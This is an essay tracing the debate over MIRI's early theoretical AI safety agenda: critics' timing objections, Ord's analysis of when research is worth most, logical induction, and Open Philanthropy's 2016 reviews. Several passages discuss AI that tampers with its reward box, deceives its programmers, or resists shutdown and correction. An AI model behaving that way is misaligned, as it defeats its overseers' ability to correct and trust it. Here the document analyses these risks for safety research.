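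Fodor and Karnofsky would accept different kinds of work as progress. Karnofsky wanted people to work towards a safe agent through experiments, so testing ideas on existing AI systems would largely meet his objection about feedback. It would not meet Fodor's objection, because experiments on existing systems do not show how to control one that nobody yet knows how to build.

Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in early 2015 that he saw no "realistic path" from the systems he was building to the ones people feared, in an interview Splinter published as *The case against killer robots*. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes his best-known remark from the interview, that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.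 It might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he was still making the comparison a year later, at a conference where he warned that robots would take people's jobs.

Ng's objection depends on when the problem would arise. He allowed that it might one day be real, and his comparison does not imply that people would be unable to solve it then. But he guessed that it was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and said he did not know. In July 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among respondents from a list of the top 100 AI researchers, the median was 2050. The comparison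 with Mars also assumes plenty of warning, since settlers would see their towns filling up and could respond over generations. Bostrom and MIRI feared that with AI, people might get only one chance.

Ng's objection has lost most of its force as AI systems have improved. That progress does not rebut Karnofsky, who expected it and thought it would make early theory obsolete.

### What theory might settle in advance

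MIRI's researchers accepted part of the critics' case. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems, it would be "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of the work of making them safe, but they hoped to begin the rest. They argued that to be justified in trusting an AI, people need to understand exactly what problem it is supposed to solve and why that particular system will solve it. An explanation of why the system works has to wait until it exists, but researchers can start describing the problem before then.

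A short section called "Why Start Now?" concedes that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but argues that failing to prepare carries substantially larger risks. It considers starting responsible because there are unanswered questions about general intelligence on which some progress seems possible. It does not estimate either risk, so a donor could not tell from it whether the work deserved money ahead of research on other catastrophic risks.

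Soares and Fallenstein, writing four years before Fodor, had a partial answer to his claim that controlling AI requires all the knowledge needed to build it. They thought people could build a superintelligent system using methods nobody properly understood, and that making it safe would take additional theoretical knowledge. Their view is compatible with Fodor's, since both imply that control requires at least as much knowledge as construction. If both are right, people will learn how to control AI only after they know how to build it, unless they can find a part of the control problem that doesn't depend on that knowledge.

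Soares tried to identify that part in *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay for MIRI, by making the problem far easier and seeing what remained unsolved. Suppose that programmers have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, and that their only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Soares observed that nobody would know how to write the program. Faster hardware wouldn't help, because the computer is already the size of Jupiter, so the programmers must lack some basic idea.

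Other problems, such as computer vision, could be solved in principle with unlimited computing power. If an indestructible box displayed pictures, asked questions about them and scored the answers, a program could treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard the hypotheses that conflict with its observations, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the answers they predict will score highest. No real computer could finish this calculation. Soares concluded that people already knew how to solve computer vision by brute force but lacked a practical method.

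The box has to be indestructible because the program only maximizes its score, and if it could tamper with the box, its best plan would probably be to open it and change the scoring. The diamond-making program receives no score, so it has to work out from its own model of the world how much diamond there is. The brute-force method cannot do this, because its hypotheses predict what the program will observe but don't label anything as a carbon atom. The program would also have to keep the same goal after learning that atoms are made of smaller particles. MIRI looked for problems like this one, which would remain even with unlimited computing power. It kept those that seemed open to progress, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

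This gives Fodor the example he asked for. A person might know what an ideal solution would do and still be unable to build anything useful, because the ideal solution takes too much computation. Soares illustrated this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a machine's steps follow from one another by necessity and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. There are far too many to search, and by Soares's count it took another 46 years to get to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. But Deep Blue's programmers knew from Shannon's work what they were approximating, which gave them a starting point that Poe lacked.

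Chess is a favourable example because its rules define winning exactly. Nobody has comparable rules for what is good for people, and Soares chose diamonds partly to avoid that difficulty. Shannon's theory also didn't let anyone predict where a particular chess program would make mistakes. People had to wait until they had a program to examine, and Soares and Fallenstein said the same would be true of AI.

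Some readers of the essay thought it was misleading to start by assuming unlimited computing power. Jacob Cannell, a commenter, wrote that real AI systems, like computer graphics, rely on approximations too complicated to analyse formally, so researchers have to experiment to find which ones work. He suggested testing for safety early, perhaps on a population of a hundred childlike AIs, and building on the safest designs. Another commenter thought the diamond puzzle came from imagining a machine with a single true model of the world. A machine with limited computing power would keep several rough models and switch between them, so the puzzle would take a different form. If so, MIRI's method might identify problems that real machines never have.

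Soares answered with the example of 1970s "expert systems", programs that reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. He wrote that their builders could have said exact solutions were impossible and rules of thumb were the best anyone could do, but they would have been wrong. Judea Pearl and others worked out a general way for programs to represent uncertain causes and effects, which replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Cannell replied that Pearl's approach had replaced them in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. In robotics, speech recognition and most other areas, he said, hand-written rules had lasted for decades, and neural networks were finally replacing them.

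Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make an AI that models the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain a method that people could follow, rather than say that they didn't know either and that it was just a big neural net that had trained for a long time. Today's leading systems are much closer to the second answer. The theory might still have helped, but this counts in favour of Karnofsky's prediction that AI would take a form the theorists had not planned for.

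MIRI's researchers agreed that testing was essential, but thought it could not be enough for a superintelligent machine. Both the essay and the agenda cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program found a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell would never have discovered this possibility by testing on a simulated board with no radio signals. MIRI concluded that people have to understand how a search works as well as watch its results. Karnofsky could have drawn the opposite lesson, since Bird and Layzell learned about the problem by building a real circuit rather than by proving a theorem.

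### What earlier technologies show

Soares thought that people were poor at forecasting technology but fairly good at working out theory decades early, with enough effort. Besides Shannon, he named Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, whose theory of computation proved useful once there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its formal foundations. Kolmogorov is a poor example, because gamblers and insurers had already been using probability for centuries. Turing and Church are better examples of theory coming first, but they worked out what computers could and could not calculate, not how to make software secure, which programmers have had to learn largely from failures. All of these examples are also famous successes, and nobody has counted the theories that people developed for machines that never arrived.

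Fodor's claim that nobody has ensured the safety of a technology in advance has at least one apparent counterexample. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, recalls that before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and release energy, and the physicists needed to know whether this reaction would sustain itself. They correctly calculated that it would lose energy faster than it produced it, which ruled out a global catastrophe without an experiment. But they were asking one precise question, about reactions whose physics they understood well, when the bomb was almost ready. Even so, in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in its fuel.

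Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933, when he realised that neutrons might start a chain reaction, five years before anybody discovered nuclear fission. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939 he urged other physicists not to publish their results on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Szilard's case shows that one person can recognise a danger from a general principle without knowing which element would make the technology work. However, he was trying to keep a weapon from an enemy, which is a different task from making a machine behave safely. Much of his effort also failed because he could not get everyone to cooperate.

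In the 1970s, biologists took precautions with genetic engineering before any known accident. Soon after they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that were stricter for experiments they judged riskier. But they already had the technique and could study its hazards in the laboratory, so this was not safety research done before the technology existed. The feared epidemics never came, and many biologists later decided that they had overestimated the danger, so it is hard to say how much harm the rules prevented.

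A researcher who attended an AI safety workshop organised by Open Philanthropy gave an example that supports the critics. In the 1890s, New York had over a hundred thousand working horses, and their manure was a serious threat to public health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. But cars replaced the horses and brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, and the planner's work would have helped with neither. Runaway horses had also killed pedestrians, however, and traffic still does, although solutions such as traffic lights and airbags came only after the technology changed. MIRI was betting that it could find problems that would similarly persist as technology changed.

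In these cases, people acted usefully in advance when they could state a specific hazard and had either well-understood science or a working technique to study it with. None of the cases comes close to a full theory of safety for a machine that nobody knew how to build. In 2012, AI safety researchers could describe their hazard only in general terms, and they had neither the science nor the technique. Their task therefore looks harder than the historical successes, but not impossible.

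### When a researcher's time is worth most

Cotton-Barratt preferred early work on existential risks if other things were equal, and Ord's essay describes ways in which they are not. He compared people planning for a distant risk to a nearsighted person who cannot make out the shape of a faraway object. A researcher who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer might later learn that AI was not the most important risk, that this was the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Nobody could blame the researcher for failing to foresee this, but the same effort would have achieved more later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done when he wrote was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

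The invented numbers in the table show how a discount that large can arise. A year of research ten years from now counts as 1.

| What could waste a year of research now | Chance that it does not |
|---|---|
| The researcher chooses the wrong problem | 0.5 |
| The problem is right but the approach is wrong | 0.4 |
| Others would have done the same work anyway | 0.7 |
| Later tools make the work easy to redo | 0.7 |

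The four chances multiply to 0.098, so the early year is worth about a tenth of the later one, even though none of the chances is extreme. The example is unfair to early work in one respect, because it assumes the later researcher will certainly avoid all four problems.

Ord thought, however, that early work was especially valuable for course setting, which means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way while there is still time to change direction. Suppose that AI safety researchers will eventually do 200 years' worth of work, and that one early year has a 5% chance of revealing how to make all of it 10% more valuable. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.1 × 200 = 1, equal to a year of later research.

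Ord also favoured work that brings more people into a field or makes them more capable. He wrote that an early hour spent on building a movement could very well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Suppose that only ten of those hours are useful and would not have happened otherwise. A researcher who spends a tenth of an early year, about five weeks, on recruitment then gains one useful year of later research. The other nine-tenths, spent on direct research, are worth about 0.09 of a later year, so the whole early year is worth slightly more than a later one. Ord's own figure was that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

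These benefits are a reason to do some technical research early, even if most of it turns out to be wrong. Ord mentioned that early research might show whether the risk was credible and persuade mainstream academics to take the subject seriously. It would also be hard to keep a movement going if its ideas stayed abstract for a long time. But Ord warned that growing too quickly could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Misguided early research may also set the field on a bad course and attract people whose skills turn out not to be needed.

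Some work also has to happen in a fixed order, just as builders have to finish the first storey of a skyscraper before the second. Suppose that making AI safe takes five successive steps, each of which needs at least four years however many people work on it. If dangerous AI is 25 years away, researchers who start now could finish with five years to spare. If they start in ten years, they will complete at most three steps, which achieves nothing if only the finished result is useful. In 2014, Ord put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years in the future, and over that range a ten-year delay could be disastrous or harmless.

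If there is a chance q that starting in ten years will be too late, the later year of research is worth 1 − q on average. The early year is still worth 0.098, so q would have to be above 90% for the early year to be worth more on these grounds alone. That threshold is too high if the early steps make the later ones possible, because the early researcher then deserves some of the credit for what the later steps achieve. Ord was less certain about this factor than about any of the others. The examples he knew from business suggested that work of this kind needs a head start of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how many years AI safety would need.

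## What MIRI's agenda proposed and how it was meant to help

MIRI's researchers wanted safety work to start with theory. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda lists the problems they hoped to work on before anyone built a machine more intelligent than people.

### Choosing the problems

A problem had to meet four conditions to get onto the list. It had to be tractable, by which Soares and Fallenstein meant concrete enough that researchers could make progress on it immediately. It had to be uncrowded, and ordinary AI research had to be unlikely to solve it anyway. Solving it had to help make AI safe in particular, not just more capable. Finally, people could not safely hand it over to an early AI system.

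These conditions ruled out some important work. Program verification, proving that software meets its specification, is crucial for reliable systems, but the agenda omits it because many researchers already studied it. Computer vision was ruled out because the work could be handed over to machines. A machine that was good at engineering could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor at first. But nobody could trust it to work out how to stop AI systems deceiving their programmers, because it might be deceiving them itself. The condition about handing work over bears on Karnofsky's prediction that better AI tools would make early theory moot. Even if the tools arrived, Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be risky to give them a crucial task before people understood exactly what the task was.

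"Tractable" has a narrower meaning here than in INT, because researchers can make immediate progress on a problem without reducing any risk. Soares and Fallenstein were more confident that people could make progress on their problems than that anyone could fully solve them. They conceded that some topics sounded like general AI theory, and that the results might make intelligent machines of any kind easier to design. They expected the results to help much more with safe machines, but could not show this in advance. Rice and Manheim (2022) report in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* that Wei Dai gave the fear of speeding up AI as a reason for abandoning his research on decision theory.

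### The three parts

The agenda has three parts, one for each thing that Soares and Fallenstein thought a safe machine would need. Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) concerns how to build a machine that reasons well and reliably pursues whatever goals people give it. It covers four topics:

- **Realistic world-models.** The standard theory of ideal learning treats the learner and its environment as separate, except for a channel that carries observations. A real machine is part of the world that it is trying to model. Soares's diamond puzzle belongs under this topic too.
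- **Decision theory.** To choose well, a program has to work out what would happen if it took each available action, but a deterministic program will only ever take one of them. Suppose it plays against an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The copy is certain to make the same choice. Standard causal reasoning ignores this, treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends betrayal.
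- **Logical uncertainty.** A machine will often know all the relevant facts without having time to work out what follows from them.
- **Vingean reflection.** The name comes from the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a more intelligent mind. A machine that designs a smarter successor cannot calculate in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs some other reason to trust it. It might argue that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound, but Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s implies that a formal system that argues this way becomes inconsistent.

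Error tolerance concerns how to keep a machine correctable when its programmers have made mistakes. One small version, the shutdown problem, is to give a machine preferences that make it shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop people from pressing it. Penalising deception does not solve the general problem, because the machine would have a reason to look for tricks that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

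Value specification concerns how to give the machine good goals. Soares and Fallenstein thought people could not write such goals down and would have to build a machine that learned them from examples. If the examples labelled happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the machine might conclude that it should build human-shaped puppets that imitate happiness. It would need to notice what the examples left unclear and ask about it.

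Soares and Fallenstein explained that HRAD accounts for four of the agenda's six topics because it raised the most questions that researchers could already work on. That reason does not show that bad reasoning was the most likely cause of a catastrophe, and they acknowledged that a more intuitive list would put more weight on constraining AI or teaching it values. A sceptic could fairly suspect that they chose the problems that were easiest to state mathematically.

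### The probability of a digit of pi

Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi. Someone betting on whether it is a 7 should put the chance at about 1 in 10, because there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this answer, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a necessary truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Since 1 + 1 = 2 has a probability of 1, the claim that the digit is a 7 must also have a probability of 1. If the digit is not a 7, similar reasoning gives the claim a probability of 0.

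Probability theory works for coin tosses because no amount of thought will reveal how a hidden coin landed. Enough calculation would reveal an unknown digit of pi, but the theory in effect assumes that everyone has already done all such calculations.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares accepted that this argument holds only if the probabilities respect every logical relation between statements. Someone could ignore those relations and assign a probability of 1/10 instead of 0 or 1. But a scheme that treats a claim and its negation as unrelated is useless for mathematics, so the difficulty is to relax the rules without abandoning them entirely.

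Soares and Fallenstein thought that nearly all of an advanced machine's reasoning would involve logical uncertainty. A machine predicting what a piece of software will do, or what will follow from a plan, is like a person guessing a digit of pi. They argued that without a theory of how to reason under this uncertainty, nobody could say what it means for such a machine to reason reliably.

### Beliefs as market prices

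MIRI's researchers announced a partial solution in September 2016. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagined a stock market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. A reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow but trustworthy process, such as a program that searches for proofs, publishes more theorems every day, and the reasoner has to get its prices right before the proofs arrive.

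The traders in this market are computer programs that look for mistakes in the prices. Suppose that, for every n, a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of pi is a 7 costs 30 cents. A trader can sell one share for each digit. About one share in ten will pay out, so the trader loses an average of 10 cents per share to payouts and keeps about 20 cents for as long as the mistake lasts. If the price were 5 cents, the trader could make money by buying instead. If the digits contain no pattern that a trader could find in a reasonable time, the price has to settle at 10 cents, where neither strategy makes a lasting profit.

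The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to plan its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation by valuing the trader's cash and shares under every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. A trader that makes a profit on 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, and so on does not exploit the market, because its possible losses also grow without limit.

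Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this criterion. Each day the program adds another trader to a pool, limits how much each trader can lose, and searches for prices at which the pool as a whole makes almost nothing. Every efficient trader eventually joins the pool, and if one of them could exploit the market, the pool could too. Because the program's prices prevent the pool from doing so, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

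Many other properties follow, usually because a trader could make unlimited money if they failed. For example, the price of each statement has to settle, because if it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. The final prices obey the laws of probability. If an efficient procedure generates a series of theorems, the later ones will also have prices close to $1 well before anybody has proved them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims until he has verified enough to trust the rest.

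The method also handles some reflective reasoning, in which a system reasons about itself. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and a share is worth $1; otherwise, it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change, so a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. If the market faces a new statement of this kind every day, the prices approach 50 cents and no contradiction arises.

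Logical induction is good evidence that the agenda was tractable in the sense its authors meant. People had recognised the problem since at least 1950. About two years after the agenda listed it as open, a small team showed that one simple condition implies twelve of the properties earlier writers had wanted.

### Why nobody can use the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues called their own account of logical uncertainty "ultimately impractical". The program wastes computing power and has no method for prioritizing questions. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run. Under the theorem about pi, the price for the nth digit on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. The program could still price the claim about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit at 90 cents tomorrow without contradicting the theorem.

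Nor can anyone calculate in general how long to wait for good prices. If a program could take any statement and name a day by which its price would be as close to $1 as anyone liked if the statement had a proof, people could find out whether the statement had a proof by checking its price on that day. No program can determine whether every statement has a proof, so no program can name such a day for every statement.

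Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 desirable properties, and their method, logical induction, has the first 12. It cannot have one of the others, which is incompatible with two of the 12, and it fails two that concern the efficient use of computing power. They left the last two open. One of these is the ability to give sensible answers about impossible situations, such as what would happen if a deterministic program took an action that it does not take. The agenda's work on decision theory needs this ability, so logical induction alone did not solve the decision theory problem.

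Soares accepted the impracticality because MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms". Earlier theories of ideal learning required calculations that no computer could finish even with unlimited time, and they did not cover mathematical statements. He saw it as progress to have a method that a computer could carry out at all.

### From theory to safer machines

MIRI meant its research to help indirectly, by improving the understanding of reasoning. It did not expect anyone to build an AI out of a logical inductor, and Soares thought advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on formal logic.

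MIRI's argument starts from the claim that people are confused about what counts as good reasoning for a reasoner that has limited time and is part of the world it reasons about. Designers who share this confusion will rely on intuition and rules of thumb, and will sometimes choose methods that fail in untested situations. With most software, people notice such failures and fix them. But a machine more intelligent than its designers might resist correction, and even a small error in how it reasons might lead to a catastrophe. The designers therefore need to understand why the machine's reasoning works.

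MIRI did not expect ordinary AI research to produce this understanding. For example, Soares and Fallenstein thought that causal reasoning, which leads an agent to betray an exact copy of itself, might be good enough for building a machine more intelligent than people. If so, developers would have little commercial reason to replace it. But even with the right goals, the machine could still make systematically bad decisions.

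Soares gave another answer to the objection that real machines will rely on rules of thumb. He wrote that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that would not work, it probably will not work well either. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) argued similarly that engineers will find it easier to build reliable systems if they can compare their approximations with an ideal method that behaves well in principle. It described logical induction as only a first step towards such ideals.

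These replies show how theory could help, but not that reliable reasoning requires it. People reason with rules of thumb, without a theory of logical uncertainty, and Soares himself remarked that they manage to trust their own thinking most of the time. MIRI's case therefore depends on advanced machines needing to be much more reliable than people.

The argument also does not show that these particular problems are the right ones. Soares wrote that MIRI's researchers mostly started from thought experiments like the diamond puzzle and pursued the obstacles that looked most revealing, rather than working backwards from imagined disasters. He said the choice of which obstacles to pursue depended on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to explain to anybody else. He hoped people would eventually be able to judge those intuitions by MIRI's record of solving problems. Until then, a donor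 who did not share them had to take much of the case on trust.

### Clear concepts or an exact theory

Defenders of HRAD sometimes had different benefits in mind. Rice and Manheim collected their arguments from papers and online discussions and sorted them into four groups.

| Argument | What the research has to produce | What it implies for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding relevant to safety | HRAD is useful, but other work may be better |
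| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | Nobody can make advanced AI safe while people remain so confused |
| Precise specification | An exact theory from which people can build at least one safe AI | Nobody can make advanced AI safe without such a theory |
| Prediction | An exact theory that roughly predicts what any advanced AI will do | Nobody can make advanced AI safe without such a theory |

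The incidental utility argument is the easiest to defend, but it cannot justify making HRAD a priority because it does not compare HRAD with anything else. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who used the prediction argument, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. The dispute between MIRI and its critics is therefore mainly about whether the research should produce clearer concepts or an exact theory for building AI.

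MIRI's staff mostly argued for clearer concepts. They compared trying to make AI safe without them to trying to reach the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. MIRI researcher Abram Demski wrote in 2018 that he did not think there was a "true decision theory out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while people were so confused about intelligence and rationality. He has also said that he expects people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, which is closer to the argument for an exact theory.

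Yudkowsky explained the value of clear concepts in an email that Soares published with his comments. Somebody who jokes that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch has noticed a difficulty without stating it precisely. Once researchers do state it precisely, others can see that it is unsolved and avoid designs that ignore it. Yudkowsky expected a solution that assumes unlimited computing power to come next, and one that works with real machine learning to come much later. He thought that the ideas eventually used would be simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that the complicated parts of the theory would not carry over to real machines. On this view, the market picture may matter more than its many pages of proofs.

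Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that clearer concepts without an exact theory will not be enough to guide the design of particular machines. Engineers can build further theory on an exact result, as physicists do, but a loose idea is like an analogy, which may help with one problem and mislead people about the next. Getting from a general idea about reasoning to a design decision takes several steps, and a loose idea may fail at any of them. Other critics pointed out that people can also clear up their confusion by studying machine learning systems or human psychology, so the need for clearer concepts is not a reason to study MIRI's topics in particular.

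An exact theory would survive more of these steps, but it may not exist. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expected the details of good reasoning to be messy. Dewey of Open Philanthropy doubted that engineers could apply such a theory to a practical system even if somebody found one. MIRI's defenders therefore face a trade-off between a less exact theory, which is more achievable but may be too vague to make a machine safer, and an exact one, which would help most but may be impossible to find or impractical to use.

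### The two assumptions in dispute

Soares thought he and his critics largely agreed about what would happen by default. Both expected the people who built the first smarter-than-human machines to lack a principled understanding of how those machines reasoned. He guessed that two disagreements on other points explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and those of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

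Soares and the advisers disagreed on two points. Soares was much more pessimistic about making advanced machines safe without understanding how they reason. He also thought it was easier for basic research to change which kind of AI people build first. He had in mind a change as large as the move from expert systems to deep learning, towards methods that would let people understand a machine's reasoning.

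The strongest case for HRAD depends on both assumptions. If people can make AI safe without a principled understanding, MIRI's theory is at most a useful extra. If they cannot, but research doesn't influence what companies build, the danger is greater and the theory does nothing to reduce it. If each assumption had an even chance of being true and the two were independent, the chance that both were true would be 1 in 4. The case also depends on whether MIRI could find the right theory in time.

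The case for an exact theory depends most on influencing developers, because someone would have to build an AI from the theory instead of using whatever method worked best at the time. Clearer concepts could help people building AI in the usual way, for instance by showing them which failures to look for.

Soares's comparison with expert systems shows that AI research can change direction completely, but it is weak evidence that theorists concerned about safety can cause such a change. Researchers turned to deep learning largely because it performed better. Methods that were easier to understand would have to compete with it on performance, or developers would need some other reason to accept weaker results.

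## What the outside reviewers of 2016 found

In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked academics and its own technical advisers to assess the quality of MIRI's theoretical research. It was deciding whether to fund MIRI, and its staff had struggled to judge the work themselves. Open Philanthropy thought few people clearly had the right background to evaluate the research, because MIRI was outside academia and many of the problems it worked on did not belong to an established subfield.

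### Who reviewed what

The reviewers looked at five results from the previous 18 months that, according to Open Philanthropy, MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. All five came from the HRAD part of MIRI's agenda, four on logical uncertainty and one on reflective reasoning. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, so the five were not simply MIRI's best. It wanted to know what one more recruit would contribute, and to avoid older papers that Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped to write.

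The other three advisers were Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who all worked on machine learning. Each of the four results that existed as papers or drafts received reviews from two of the four advisers. Open Philanthropy also says it commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, although its figures for the individual papers add up to only seven reviews. The remaining result, logical induction, had no external reviewer because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it to Christiano and Dewey, who wrote reviews.

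The external reviewers judged whether each paper was sound, new and difficult, and whether it improved understanding of how to reason without the time to work out everything that follows from what one knows. Open Philanthropy put the questions about AI risk to the advisers instead, asking whether each paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI, how far it got, and how it compared with other approaches. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety. The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day to discuss their views.

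About half of the reviews are public. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external reviews and four by advisers. One adviser did not give permission to publish.

### A program that checks its own successor

A program that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file might require a proof that a new version of itself will also leave the file alone before installing it. The new version will apply the same test to later versions, so the old one has to determine whether the proofs its successor accepts are reliable. This is a small case of Vingean reflection. Because of Gödel's results, the program can't simply prove that a successor that reasons exactly as it does is reliable.

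Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a partial way around this in HOL, a formal logic that computers use to check proofs. Each version of the program makes slightly stronger assumptions than the version it checks. The assumptions concern inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities so large that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove they exist. Fallenstein and Kumar showed that if a statement follows inside a model of HOL that assumes n of these infinities, it is true provided that n + 1 of them exist. A program that assumes five can therefore trust a successor that assumes four, which can trust one that assumes three, and so on until a successor assumes none.

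The external reviewer called the paper "an important milestone." Experts already knew that a system could check its own kind of proof only with some such series of levels, but as far as the reviewer knew, nobody had built a working version of any depth in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, and that they could probably finish it in well under a year. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not applied the method to an actual self-updating program, and they did not seem to have built the part that would check proofs from inside the logic. The reviewer thought it hard to predict whether the approach would work at a realistic scale.

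Both advisers who reviewed the paper doubted that it addressed a real problem. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped. Even for an AI that worked by proving theorems, this adviser thought there were easier solutions, such as adding a new axiom for each generation, up to any fixed number of generations. The external reviewer described Fallenstein and Kumar's chains as also having a fixed length, so the easier method may be closer to theirs than the adviser suggested. The adviser rated the work "less promising than usual" for AI safety.

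The other adviser rated the paper more favourably. They thought its assumptions about future AI were moderately less plausible than those behind some other safety research, but that the work was clearly more relevant if those assumptions held. Overall, they considered it about as promising as other research proposals they had seen, including those to the Future of Life Institute.

Soares replied that MIRI wanted to encourage software verification researchers to develop tools for self-modifying programs, which he did not expect them to do by default. MIRI did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers. Kumar was already leading a follow-up project, but progress was slow because HOL needed more development. Soares accepted that a fixed number of generations would help "in a sense", but he thought it treated a symptom of a deeper problem, which was that the best existing models of abstract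 reasoning could not handle a reasoner that thinks about itself.

### Probabilities that settle too slowly

Two of the published papers concerned logical uncertainty. In one, Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares looked for a good way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. No program can take any statement of arithmetic and return a probability consistent with those it gives all the others, so they settled for a program that takes a statement and a number n and returns an estimate. As n grows, the program runs for longer and its estimates approach consistent probabilities.

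They also wanted related statements to get consistent estimates before then. For example, "this program stops within 10 steps" implies "this program stops within 100 steps". In a series of such statements, where the number of steps increases by one each time, the estimates have to settle on a single value. Garrabrant and his co-authors called this set of requirements uniform coherence, and later inductive coherence, and proved that a program could meet it.

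One of Open Philanthropy's external reviewers thought the theorems appeared correct and were fairly straightforward, but did not see how they would help anyone who has to decide in limited time. The program's running time is double-exponential in n. If it takes 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second needs about four seconds for n = 5 and almost 600 years for n = 6. Stopping early is risky for much the same reason as with logical induction. The reviewer strongly suspected that there was no general way to tell how far an early estimate was from its final value.

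The reviewer had further objections that faster computers would not remove. Nobody had explained why these requirements were the right ones for a reasoner to satisfy. It was unclear whether the final probabilities would mean anything useful for statements that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute. There was also no obvious way to include what somebody already believed. The reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and had a similar reaction, describing the researchers as smart but with "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was still enthusiastic about the general area and very interested in the broader question of how a reasoner with limited resources should estimate probabilities.

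Another external reviewer was "not extremely impressed", though they thought others might reasonably disagree. They wanted natural examples in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods do not.

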